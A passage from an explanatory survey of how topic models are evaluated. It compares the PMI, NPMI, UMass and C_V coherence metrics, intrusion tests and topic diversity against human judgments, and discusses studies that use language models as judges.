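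Fit and human judgment can also favour the same number of topics. In *Personalized insights into liver disease management*, an LDA analysis of online medical consultations, perplexity on the patients' accounts fell by 42.3% between 5 and 10 topics and by less than 5% on average with each further increase. An expert panel also favoured 10 topics, with a mean rating of 4.2 out of 5. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the researchers looked for the point where perplexity levelled off. Choosing the lowest perplexity would probably have given them more topics than the panel wanted.

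Studies that use a coherence metric instead of human judges have found that models with better likelihood can have more coherent topics or less coherent ones. *Extracting Topical Phrases from Clinical Documents* (2016) presents a model that beat other phrase-based topic models on both coherence and perplexity, where lower perplexity means better likelihood. In *Continual Neural Topic Model* (2025), changing a single setting of one model from 0.90 to 0.10 lowered both perplexity and topic quality on two collections of scientific publications. So a trade-off can occur within a particular model, but it isn't a general property of topic models.

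Some papers cite the 2009 study for more than it measured. Lau and colleagues write that perplexity "correlates negatively with topic interpretability", and Lund, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Evaluation of Local Topic Quality*, also call the correlation negative. Bhatia and colleagues call it low, which is closer to what the data can support. None of these three papers compares likelihood with human judgments on new data. Chang and colleagues put their data online, so someone could still run the missing test, with separate comparisons for each number of topics, but it would have little statistical power with only eighteen fitted models.

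Chang and colleagues advised developers of topic models to focus on evaluating performance in real tasks instead of optimising likelihood. The advice applies to intrusion scores too, because people don't use topic models to find planted words. In *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, Doogan and Buntine make a similar objection to automated coherence measures, which are modelled on human tests that differ from how people actually use topics. It also matters who will read the topics, since the physicians in the clinical study did significantly better than the students on both intrusion tasks. Those topics were meant to help physicians review patients' charts, so the real test would be whether physicians find what they need faster, or overlook less, with the topics than without them.

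## How can coherence be computed from word counts?

Intrusion tests and ratings require new human judgments for every model, which is impractical when a researcher wants to compare dozens of settings. Coherence metrics use word counts instead. They assume that words from the same theme tend to occur near each other. For example, "pig" and "cow" often appear in the same passage, while "pig" and "legislation" rarely do. A metric takes a topic's top words, looks up how often each pair occurs together in a reference corpus, and combines the results into one number.

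### PMI and NPMI

Newman and colleagues took the ten top words of a topic and scored each of the 45 pairs by its pointwise mutual information (PMI). Their metric, often called UCI coherence, is the average over all pairs:

$$C_{\text{UCI}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N}\text{PMI}(w_i,w_j), \qquad \text{PMI}(w_i,w_j)=\log\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of top words and $w_i$ is one of them. $P(w_i)$ is the share of text windows that contain $w_i$, and $P(w_i,w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. A window is a stretch of text, in this case ten words long, that slides over the reference corpus. If two words occur independently, their PMI is zero. A positive value means they occur together more often than chance predicts.

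PMI has no fixed maximum. For two words that never occur apart it equals $-\log P(w_i)$, which grows as the words get rarer. Lau and colleagues saw the effect in two topics to which people had given the highest possible rating. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, "electron, laser, magnetic, voltage, wavelength" had a PMI score of 0.54 and "city, county, district, population, town" only 0.34. "Electron" occurred 0.3 million times in their reference corpus and "city" 22 million times. Normalised PMI (NPMI) removes this difference in scale by dividing by the largest value that the pair could have reached:

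$$\text{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\text{PMI}(w_i,w_j)}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

It is −1 for words that never occur together, 0 for independent words and 1 for words that never occur apart. Both topics scored 0.52.

Suppose that a reference corpus has one million windows, and that two words occur in 1,000 and 2,000 of them. Chance predicts 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.002, or 2, windows with both. If there are really 200, the PMI is ln 100, or 4.61. Dividing by −ln 0.0002, or 8.52, gives an NPMI of 0.54. The table compares this pair with two others:

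| Windows with each word | Windows with both | Expected by chance | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 4.61 | 0.54 |
| 10 and 10 | 8 | 0.0001 | 11.29 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 8 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

NPMI is high for words that rarely appear without each other, even if they occur only a few times. If a ten-word window moves forward one word at a time, a word that occurs once in the corpus is in ten windows, and two such words with one word between them share eight. The rare pair's score of 0.96 could therefore come from a single sentence.

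The last pair could be "lorry" and "truck". The words mean nearly the same thing, but most writers use only one of them, so the two rarely appear in the same window. A judge would group them at once, but the formula would score them as almost unrelated.

### Counting documents instead of windows

Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, proposed a metric that needs no outside corpus, because it uses the documents on which the topic model was trained. Later papers call it UMass coherence:

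$$C_{\text{UMass}} = \sum_{m=2}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{D(v_m,v_l)+1}{D(v_l)}$$

The words $v_1,\ldots,v_M$ are the topic's $M$ most probable words, in descending order. $D(v_l)$ is the number of documents that contain $v_l$, and $D(v_m,v_l)$ is the number that contain both words. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Each term is roughly the log probability that a document with the higher-ranked word also contains the lower-ranked one. Scores are normally negative, and values closer to zero indicate greater coherence.

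One of their topics, from research abstracts of the US National Institutes of Health, begins "aging, lifespan, globin". "Aging" occurs in 487 documents, 53 of which also contain "lifespan", so this pair contributes ln((53 + 1)/487), or −2.20. No document contains both "aging" and "globin", a blood protein, so that pair contributes ln((0 + 1)/487), or −6.19. Several more pairs like this one gave the topic one of the lowest scores in the model. The topic mixes words about ageing with words about blood diseases, and only the common word "human" connects them.

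Mimno and colleagues call such a topic "chained" and note that an intrusion test can miss it. Another chained topic combined words about cannabinoids with "cxcr4", which is related to them only in that both involve receptors, yet eight out of ten experts still found the planted word "virus". A metric that checks every pair can detect chaining because words from different halves of the list rarely occur together.

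Each term divides by the count of only one word, so common words get good scores too easily. "Human" occurs in 4,347 documents, including 27 of the 39 that contain "globin". That pair contributes ln(28/39), or −0.33, which is much better than the score for "aging" and "lifespan". PMI would also divide by the count for "human".

### C_V, step by step

Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*, treated a metric as a combination of four choices: how to divide up the word list, how to count, how to score the parts, and how to average the scores. They tried 237,912 combinations and parameter settings. The one that agreed best with human ratings is called $C_V$, and it works as follows:

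1. Slide a window of 110 words over the reference corpus and count the windows that contain each top word and each pair.
2. For each top word, list its NPMI with all $N$ top words, including itself. This list is the word's vector, $\mathbf{v}_i$.
3. Add up the $N$ vectors to get one vector for the whole topic.
4. Calculate the cosine between each word's vector and the topic's vector. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
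5. Average the $N$ cosines.

As a formula, this is

$$C_V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\ \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_j\Big), \qquad \mathbf{v}_i=\big(\text{NPMI}(w_i,w_1),\ldots,\text{NPMI}(w_i,w_N)\big)$$

The vectors help with pairs like "lorry" and "truck", which are related but seldom occur together. Röder and colleagues give the example of two competing car brands, which texts seldom mention together although both occur with "road" and "speed". Suppose these four words make up a topic, and every pair has an NPMI of 0.4 except the two brands, which have 0. The brands' vectors are (1, 0, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4, 0.4), and the cosine between them is 0.24. The brands now count as related because both occur with "road" and "speed", but this only works if those two words are among the topic's top words.

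A list of unrelated words scores above zero on $C_V$. If the NPMI between every pair of different words is zero, each word's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and every cosine is $1/\sqrt{N}$. That is 0.45 for five words and 0.32 for ten, so scores for lists of different lengths are not comparable. The figure for ten words fits the results that Röder and colleagues reported for a 200-topic model of Wikipedia, where the five worst topics scored between 0.27 and 0.35. The best topic, whose words included "company, sell, corporation, own, acquire", scored 0.94.

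### Do the metrics predict human ratings?

Newman and colleagues tested their metric on 237 topics from LDA models of 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books. Nine people rated every topic from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful). Average PMI, computed with counts from Wikipedia, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the ratings in both collections. A single rater's correlation with the rest of the group was 0.73 for news and 0.78 for books, so the formula predicted the group's opinion about as well as one of its members. Newman and colleagues also tried scores based on WordNet, a hand-built network of word meanings, but the best reached only 0.38 on news and 0.66 on books.

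In a study by Mimno and colleagues, two neuroscience experts classed 148 topics as good (90), intermediate (21) or bad (37). Given one random good topic and one random intermediate or bad topic, the document-count metric would rank the good one higher 87% of the time, compared with 64% for PMI. The researchers appear to have calculated PMI from the same document counts, so this isn't a fair test of the version that uses short windows in Wikipedia.

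Aletras and Stevenson (2013), in *Evaluating Topic Coherence Using Distributional Semantics*, found almost the opposite. They collected ratings for 300 topics, 100 each from *New York Times* articles, newsgroup messages and genomics papers. The raters were university staff and graduate students, and only people from medicine and biomedical engineering rated the genomics topics. NPMI's rank correlations with the ratings were 0.74 to 0.76, slightly higher than PMI's 0.71 to 0.73. Comparing vectors of NPMI values, an idea later used in $C_V$, raised the correlation to as much as 0.80. The document-count metric had correlations of −0.39, 0.34 and −0.40, so on two collections it tended to give higher scores to topics that people rated lower.

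That result seems to depend on details of the calculation. Röder and colleagues recalculated the metric for the same genomics topics and ratings, and obtained a correlation of 0.51 using counts from the genomics papers and 0.44 using counts from Wikipedia. They used a different type of correlation, but that alone is unlikely to explain the change from −0.40 to 0.51. They also replaced the added 1 with a tiny constant, which greatly increases the penalty for words that never occur together. They suggest that different preprocessing may cause such discrepancies.

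Their comparison covers six sets of rated topics, including the three from Aletras and Stevenson and the two that Lau and colleagues had workers rate. The table gives the correlation with human ratings when the counts come from Wikipedia:

| Source of the topics | Top words | UMass | PMI | NPMI | $C_V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 10 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Genomics papers | 10 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
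| *New York Times*, 2013 ratings | 10 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| *New York Times*, 2014 ratings | 5 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Wikipedia articles on films | 5 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

$C_V$ has the highest average, but Röder and colleagues chose it from a huge number of candidates because it did best on these same ratings, so some of its lead is probably luck. They repeated the search six times, leaving out one set each time, and $C_V$ or a close variant always won, so the choice looks stable. They did not report how well each winner did on the set left out, which would have been a better test.

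### How much do the settings matter?

An NPMI score means little unless the reader knows the reference corpus, window size and number of top words. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* surveyed neural topic modelling papers and found that about three quarters did not explicitly name the reference corpus.

**Reference corpus.** A large general corpus gives reliable counts, while a specialised one reflects how specialists use words. For the newsgroup topics, the correlation between NPMI and human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.78 when Röder and colleagues took the counts from Wikipedia instead of the newsgroup messages. For the genomics topics, the same switch to Wikipedia lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. The genomics corpus was about forty times larger than the newsgroup corpus, so it may already have had enough text for reliable counts.

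**Window size.** A ten-word window counts words that occur in the same phrase or sentence, whereas whole-document counts also include words pages apart. Röder and colleagues tried sliding windows of 10 to 300 words. NPMI agreed well with human judgments at any size above 50, and PMI did best at 70, so the original ten words were probably too few. Papers still use different sizes. *Reinforcement Learning for Topic Models* (2023) mentions one study that calculated NPMI with 20-word windows and another that used whole documents. Document counts are much faster to compute. For 100 topics and all of Wikipedia, UMass, which uses document counts, took 14 seconds, while NPMI took 356.

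**Number of top words.** A stray word lowers the score more in a shorter list, because it affects 4 of the 10 pairs in a five-word list but 9 of the 45 pairs in a ten-word list. If related words have an NPMI of 0.3 with each other and the stray word has 0 with all of them, the topic scores 0.18 with five words and 0.24 with ten. Correlations with human ratings were higher for the ten-word sets in the table, but those sets came from different topics and raters, so the number of words may not be the only reason.

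### Automating the intrusion test

The metrics so far predict ratings. Lau and colleagues also automated the intrusion test itself, using the word lists from the 2009 experiment. For every word in a list, including the intruder, their program adds up three measures of association with the other words:

$$\sum_{j}\log\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)P(w_j)}, \qquad \sum_{j}\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_j)}, \qquad \sum_{j}\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)}$$

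The first measure is PMI. The second is high if $w_i$ tends to appear where the other words do, and the third is high if the other words tend to appear where $w_i$ does. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", "apple" should have low values on all three. A ranking algorithm, SVM-rank, learns from examples how to weight the measures to identify the intruder. Training needs no human labels, since the researchers know which word they planted. A topic's automatic score is how well the program finds its intruders.

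To stand in for human judges, the program should miss the intruders that people miss. If it found every intruder, its accuracy could not measure coherence. When averaged over each model's topics, the program's accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.95 on Wikipedia and 0.91 on the *Times*. For single topics, the correlation was only 0.55 to 0.65, depending on the corpora and on whether the program used PMI or NPMI.

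Human judges don't agree perfectly on single topics either. Lau and colleagues collected about twelve more judgments for each of 600 topics and split the judges into two random groups. The two groups' accuracies correlated at 0.74 and 0.77 on the two corpora. With counts from matching corpora, the NPMI version of the program correlated with human accuracy at 0.57 and 0.61 over single topics, so it was somewhat less reliable than a second group of people. Average NPMI, which needs no training, did about as well as the program, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.63.

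### Why whole models are easier to score than single topics

NPMI also correlated more strongly with people's ratings for whole models than for single topics. The correlation was 0.90 for models and 0.64 for topics on Wikipedia, and 0.98 for models and 0.74 for topics on the *Times*.

Averaging probably explains most of the gap. With eight judges and a true accuracy of 75%, chance typically moves a single topic's score by about 15 percentage points, but the average of 100 topics by only 1.5. The metric's errors, such as a low score for "lorry" and "truck", also partly cancel across many topics.

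Suppose that the metric and the judges both measure a topic's true quality, each with independent errors. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.25 across topics and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.20, the correlation for single topics is 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.20²), or 0.61. Averaging over 100 topics per model reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 0.02. If the models' average quality has a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation across models is 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.02²), or 0.86, even though the metric is no better at judging a single topic.

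Errors that affect most of a model's topics in the same direction don't cancel out. PMI correlated with ratings at 0.53 for single Wikipedia topics but only 0.49 for whole models. This could be because PMI tends to give rare words higher scores, which would raise the score of any model whose topics contain more of them.

The correlations for whole models are also uncertain because each corpus had only nine models. Even if we treat the models as independent, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 0.98. All nine were older types of topic model, and later studies found that the metrics can rank one newer model above others when people see no difference between them. The lower correlations for individual topics are the ones that matter when deciding which topics to hide from users.

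### Topic diversity

Like intrusion tests and ratings, coherence metrics score one topic at a time and can miss near-identical topics. Researchers therefore also report topic diversity:

$$\text{TD} = \frac{|U|}{K \cdot N}$$

$K$ is the number of topics, $N$ is the number of top words taken from each, and $|U|$ is the number of different words among them. If fifty topics with ten top words each contain 400 different words in total, diversity is 400/500, or 0.8. The maximum is 1. The minimum is $1/K$, here 0.02, and not 0 as Prouteau and colleagues state, because fifty identical lists still contain ten different words.

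Mimno and colleagues had this problem when they built a topic model that boosts words that occur together in documents. When the boost included very common words, the model spread those words over many topics and produced large numbers of near-duplicates. They measured this with a divergence that is 0 for identical topics and 1 for topics with no words in common. Among 200 topics, the 100 most similar pairs had an average divergence of 0.29, compared with 0.67 for ordinary LDA. Excluding the common words from the boost raised the average to 0.82.

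The document-count metric gives such topics high scores. Two unrelated words that each occur in half of all documents will appear together in about a quarter of them, which gives the pair a score of ln 0.5, or −0.69. The documentation that Quantargo hosts for the topic modelling package stm warns that a couple of topics full of the most common words are enough to achieve high coherence. It recommends also checking exclusivity, which measures how specific a topic's top words are to that topic.

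A model that finds fifty clear and separate themes would score well on both coherence and diversity, but the two can also be inversely related. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025), which applies topic models to Italian court judgments, describes them that way. In *Vectorized Bayesian Inference for Latent Dirichlet-Tree Allocation* (2026), one fitting method generally had better coherence and another had better diversity. Diversity is easy to achieve without coherence, since random lists of different words have a diversity of 1.

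Some papers combine coherence and diversity into one score. *Reinforcement Learning for Topic Models* multiplies them, and *$S^3$* (2024) takes their geometric mean, with a coherence score based on similarity between word vectors instead of counts. Combining them hides what is wrong with a model, since a coherence of 0.2 with a diversity of 0.9 gives the same product as 0.3 with 0.6. Diversity also compares words only by their spelling. Two topics with the top words "car, driver, road" and "cars, drivers, roads" count as completely different, although anyone doing the topic word mixing task would probably see them as one topic.

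## Do coherence metrics and language-model judges agree with people?

The studies that first compared coherence metrics with human judgments used LDA and related models. Many newer topic models are neural networks, and their developers adopted the metrics without repeating those comparisons. When *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* repeated them in 2021, one of three models scored clearly highest on NPMI, but people found all three about equally coherent. Later studies found similar disagreements on tweets and academic articles. Some researchers now use language models as judges instead, but not all of them have checked these models' judgments against people's.

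### The 2021 comparison

The researchers first surveyed forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better coherence than earlier models. None included human judgments of the topics. Only five tuned every model they compared, and only eleven reported repeated runs or significance tests. Several used a version of NPMI that treats whole documents as windows. According to the survey, nobody had compared this version with human judgments.

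The researchers then fitted three models with 50 topics each to Wikipedia and to *New York Times* articles. The models were LDA, D-VAE (a neural relative of LDA whose topics do not have to be probability distributions) and ETM, which uses word vectors. For each model, they tried many settings and kept those with the best NPMI.

They used simulations to decide how many judges they needed. In each simulation, one of two 50-topic models had four fewer coherent topics than the other. Detecting this difference 90% of the time took 15 judges per topic for ratings and 25 for word intrusion. By this standard, the eight judges per topic in the 2009 experiment were too few.

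On Wikipedia, D-VAE had the highest average NPMI at 0.256, well ahead of LDA in second place at 0.156. The models differed much less in human evaluations. Average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8 on a three-point scale, and intrusion accuracies were roughly between 70% and 80%. D-VAE did better than LDA on intrusion but worse on ratings, so the best model depended on which human test was used.

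The table gives the rank correlations between human scores for single topics and metrics computed with word counts from Wikipedia. The second and fourth rows exclude judges who said they did not know a topic's words.

| Topics from | Judges | NPMI and ratings | NPMI and intrusion | $C_V$ and ratings | $C_V$ and intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | all | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
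| *New York Times* | knew the words | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Wikipedia | all | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia | knew the words | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

These correlations are all positive but lower than those from older models. Lau and colleagues found correlations of 0.64 and 0.74 between NPMI and ratings of single topics. People also agreed with one another much better than with the metrics. The average correlation between one judge's scores and the mean of the others was 0.75.

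The researchers estimated how often a higher average NPMI means a better model, which a correlation of 0.4 doesn't show. They drew two random sets of 50 topics from their pool of 150, treated them as the output of two models, and tested whether their scores differed. They repeated this 1,000 times. When NPMI differed significantly between the sets, human scores showed no matching difference in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the corpora and the human task. For $C_V$, this false discovery rate was 19% to 45%. The metrics also missed real differences. When NPMI didn't differ significantly, human scores did in 47% to 78% of cases.

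These error rates apply to sets of similar quality, because both sets came from the same pool. A metric would probably be wrong less often when comparing a good model with a very bad one. But the rates matter because developers usually want to know whether a new model is slightly better than the last.

### Abbreviations, house listings and obituaries

One reason for the disagreement is that specialised vocabulary gets high scores. Words such as "spore, basidia, mycologist, hyphae" seldom occur outside texts about fungi, so nearly every pair has a high NPMI. Judges who knew these words rated a D-VAE topic containing them 2.6 on average, while those who didn't rated it 2.1. Judges reported knowing the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. Across all the topics, fewer judges tended to know the words when NPMI or $C_V$ was higher, with a correlation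 of −0.29.

The topics on which NPMI and people disagreed most show that unfamiliar words are only part of the problem. These five come from the *New York Times*:

| First words of the topic | Model | NPMI | Rating (1–3) | Intrusion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | D-VAE | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | LDA | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| condolences, mourns, mourn, board of directors, heartfelt | D-VAE | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
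| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | D-VAE | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, New York, New York City | LDA | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first topic consists of financial abbreviations that the newspaper often printed together. Most judges could not see what they had in common and rated the topic poorly, yet 77% found the intruder. An ordinary word may stand out in a list of abbreviations, even to someone who doesn't know what "6mo" means. This could partly explain why D-VAE did better on intrusion than on ratings.

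The second topic comes from real-estate listings and the third from obituaries. Both are real themes of the newspaper, and someone familiar with its property pages would understand why "taxes" appears next to "bedroom". Someone without that context could reasonably pick "taxes" as the intruder. Only 23% of judges found the planted word in either topic, barely more than the 17% expected from guessing. Intrusion accuracy can therefore be low because the judges did not know the collection well enough, even if the model grouped related words.

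NPMI, however, scored the last two topics too low. Nearly everyone could see that the words belonged together, but such words may not often appear within ten words of each other.

Unfamiliar words don't fully explain the metrics' errors. Leaving out judges who did not know the words raised the correlations, but the lowest false discovery rate was still 16%. This filter also can't help with the house listings, because everyone knows what "bedroom" and "taxes" mean.

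### When coherence becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* raises the question of whether this has happened to coherence metrics. Developers target NPMI whenever they fit many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score.

Suppose that NPMI and readability are normally distributed across 100 versions of a model, with a correlation of 0.5. The version with the highest NPMI will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on NPMI, but only 1.25 above it on readability. It is still a much better choice than a random version. But a developer who treats NPMI as a measure of readability will overestimate its advantage by a factor of two on average, because picking the highest score favors versions whose NPMI is high relative to their readability.

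The errors may also favour certain kinds of topics. If specialised vocabulary raises NPMI, choosing settings by NPMI will tend to produce models full of it. The 2021 researchers chose all their settings this way, which may have made D-VAE's topics more obscure than necessary. They did not have people judge models chosen by another criterion, so we can't tell how large this effect was.

The researchers also suspected that NPMI unfairly favors topic models built on word vectors. Word vectors are closely related to tables of PMI values, so these models could get a good score without describing the documents well. The researchers' own results don't support this, since ETM, the only one of the three models that used word vectors, had the lowest NPMI. A stronger concern of theirs is that some neural models have much higher NPMI than any model in the study by Lau and colleagues, and the correlation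 found at lower values may not hold at higher ones.

### Tweets and philosophy articles

Doogan and Buntine tested coherence metrics on the kind of text social scientists often analyse. They collected 1.8 million tweets with the hashtag #Auspol, which people use to discuss Australian politics, and worked with a subset of about 124,000. They fitted LDA and MetaLDA, a model designed for short texts, and recruited four Australian researchers with different political views as judges.

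In Doogan and Buntine's study, each judge read 780 lists of ten top words and wrote a label for each, or "NA" if none came to mind. Earlier studies had asked people whether they could label a topic, but people are poor at predicting their own performance, so Doogan and Buntine had the judges write the labels. Two experts also read the 30 most representative tweets for each of 120 topics and described what the tweets had in common. The coherence metrics and these tasks produced different rankings of the topics. Doogan and Buntine concluded that for some specialised collections, coherence metrics may not identify the most suitable model or the best number of topics.

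Reading the tweets also checks whether the model assigned its topics to the right text. Lund and colleagues tested this for single words. They showed people a passage with one word underlined and asked which of five topics fitted it best. One of the five was the topic the model had assigned to the word. Within each of three corpora, coherence explained 38% to 49% of the variation between models in how often people agreed with the model. A metric of how far a topic's word probabilities differ from those of the whole corpus explained 61% to 70%.

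Prouteau and colleagues found an even sharper disagreement between $C_V$ and word intrusion. They applied six methods for finding topics to 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals, running each method with about 10, 25 and 50 topics. Ten philosophy students made nearly 4,000 judgments, with five students working on word intrusion and five on topic word mixing. All ten had training in philosophy of science, so unfamiliar words should have been less of a problem than with online workers.

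Besides LDA and Top2Vec, the methods were BERTopic, which clusters vectors that represent whole documents, NMF, which splits a table of word frequencies into two non-negative tables, and two versions of a clustering method called CFMF. The ranges below cover the three sizes of each model:

| Method | $C_V$ | Topic diversity | Place by $C_V$ | Place by intrusion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80 | 0.98–1.00 | 1 | 6 |
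| CFMF | 0.69–0.72 | 0.81–0.96 | 2 | 5 |
| CFMF-emb | 0.67–0.70 | 0.73–0.90 | 3 | 2 |
| NMF | 0.59–0.67 | 0.78–0.90 | 4 | 3 |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62 | 0.66–0.79 | 5 | 1 |
| LDA | 0.47–0.55 | 0.66–0.80 | 6 | 4 |

Top2Vec had the highest $C_V$ and the lowest intrusion accuracy, at 0.693. BERTopic had the second-lowest $C_V$ and the highest accuracy, at 0.900. The rank correlation between $C_V$ and accuracy was −0.6 over all six methods, but with so few methods, a value at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in four. The confidence intervals for individual models are also wide. The results are good evidence that $C_V$ ranked Top2Vec too high and BERTopic too low, but not that a higher $C_V$ generally means a less coherent topic.

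These results might have arisen because some methods had easier intruders than others. Prouteau and colleagues used word vectors to measure how close each intruder was in meaning to the topic words. Closeness correlated weakly with accuracy (−0.145), explaining only about 2% of the variation between items. BERTopic and Top2Vec happened to have the easier intruders, though Top2Vec still came last. Correcting for this difference lowered BERTopic's accuracy by 1.35 percentage points and did not change the order of the six methods.

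Top2Vec's high $C_V$ more likely comes from the combination of its word lists and the reference corpus. Top2Vec lists the words whose vectors are closest to the centre of a cluster, and these may be rare. The word counts for $C_V$ came from the same philosophy articles, where a few papers on a narrow subject could make rare words look strongly related. Prouteau and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suggest using broader sources of word meaning, such as vectors trained on large general collections.

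Topic diversity predicted human judgments better. Top2Vec, which had the highest diversity, also had the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on topic word mixing, at 0.800. CFMF-emb came second with 0.746, ahead of CFMF, even though CFMF had higher diversity. This may be because judges consider what words mean, while the diversity formula compares only their spelling. The task also partly tests whether the words within a topic fit together, because if they don't, judges may think they come from two topics.

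### Language models as judges

Word counts can't represent everything a reader knows about words, so researchers have started to give the human tasks to language models. *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) describes an early version. A chatbot receives a topic's top words and has to name the topic in one word and list every word that doesn't fit. The score is

$$\text{CTC}_{\text{Intrusion}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{|I_i|}{m}\right)$$

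where $n$ is the number of topics, $m$ is the number of words shown for each and $|I_i|$ is the number of words that the chatbot rejects for topic $i$. A topic of ten words with two rejected words contributes 0.8. Despite its name, this is not an intrusion test in the 2009 sense, because the researchers don't plant a word. Without a known right answer, a lenient chatbot that rejects nothing gives every topic a perfect score.

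In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2023), Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues gave language models the standard rating and intrusion tasks and compared their answers with people's. According to the summary by Denley, Nicol and Chantler in *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), the language models' ratings correlated more strongly with human judgments than the usual metrics did, and their intrusion accuracy was close to people's.

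A language model can be as accurate as people and still disagree with them about many topics. Suppose that a person and a language model each find the intruder in 75% of topics, but their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 56% of topics and both wrong in 6%, so in the remaining 38% only one will find the intruder. A useful judge, like the program that Lau and colleagues trained, has to miss the intruders that people miss. Language models may not do this when a topic consists of specialised words, because they have probably seen words like "basidia" far more often than most people have. This would be an advantage for an audience of biologists, but it would hide that other readers can't understand the topic.

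*LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also uses language models for this purpose. Prouteau and colleagues list it among approaches to word intrusion and coherence rating, but don't report how well the models' judgments matched people's.

Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, changed the task as well as the judge. They wanted to imitate how social scientists actually use topics, which is to read some documents, work out a category and then apply it to other documents. Their procedure has three steps:

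1. The judge reads a topic's top 15 words and seven of its documents, and writes a label.
2. The judge sees seven more documents, from strongly to weakly related to the topic according to the model, and scores how well each fits the label from 1 to 5.
3. The judge ranks these seven documents by how well they represent the category.

A topic is rated higher the more closely the judge's scores and ranks match the model's own ordering of the documents. Because the judge reads documents, a misleading word list matters less. One topic from US Congress bills has the top words "act, consumer, credit, employee, card", which could easily be about credit cards. After reading the documents, people and a language model mostly gave it labels about employment, such as "Labor Laws and Protections".

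The language model gets nearly the same instructions. In the second step, the score is the average of the five possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each. A probability of 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "5" would give a score of 4.4. Ranking seven documents at once is difficult for a language model, so the researchers have it compare each of the 21 pairs, and they calculate a ranking from the results.

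To check the language models, Hoyle and colleagues recruited at least four people per topic for 48 topics from Wikipedia articles and Congress bills. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from an individual human judge. This standard is easier to meet for the bills than for Wikipedia, because people agreed less about the bills. On the second step, Krippendorff's alpha (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.31 and 0.37 for bills and between 0.55 and 0.71 for Wikipedia. It was 0.80 in a pilot study with clusters made from Wikipedia's own categories, so the task was clear enough. In the same human judgments, LDA did at least as well as BERTopic and one other newer method.

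Denley and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to study whether the old metrics still work on specialised text. They fitted BERTopic to patents on laser technology, patents on detectors for single photons, and Australian court cases. For each corpus they had 90 models, with between 20 and 320 topics. GPT-4o looked for a planted word among five topic words, and the researchers compared its accuracy with three coherence metrics:

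| Rank correlation with GPT-4o's intrusion accuracy | Laser patents | Photon-detector patents | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.63 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| $C_V$ | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| UMass | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

NPMI was strongly related to the judge's accuracy on both sets of patents but unrelated to it on court cases. On court cases, NPMI also correlated negatively with GPT-4o's coherence ratings, at −0.34. Denley and colleagues don't explain why the legal corpus is different. Court reports and patents both contain many stock phrases, so although such phrases could raise NPMI for words that don't share a theme, they don't clearly explain the difference.

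UMass did well on all three corpora, although it was usually the weakest metric in comparisons with people. The number of topics may be part of the reason. As it rose from 20 to 320, the average UMass score fell, and GPT-4o's average accuracy fell from 66% to 59%. Two measures that both get worse with more topics will correlate even if they disagree about models with the same number of topics. Denley and colleagues thought they had too little data for a firm conclusion about UMass.

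They also did not ask people to judge any of these topics. They relied on the earlier comparison by Stammbach and colleagues, whose results may not hold for patents and court cases. The table shows that NPMI and GPT-4o give conflicting results on legal topics, but not which is closer to a lawyer's judgment.

### The case for cheap metrics

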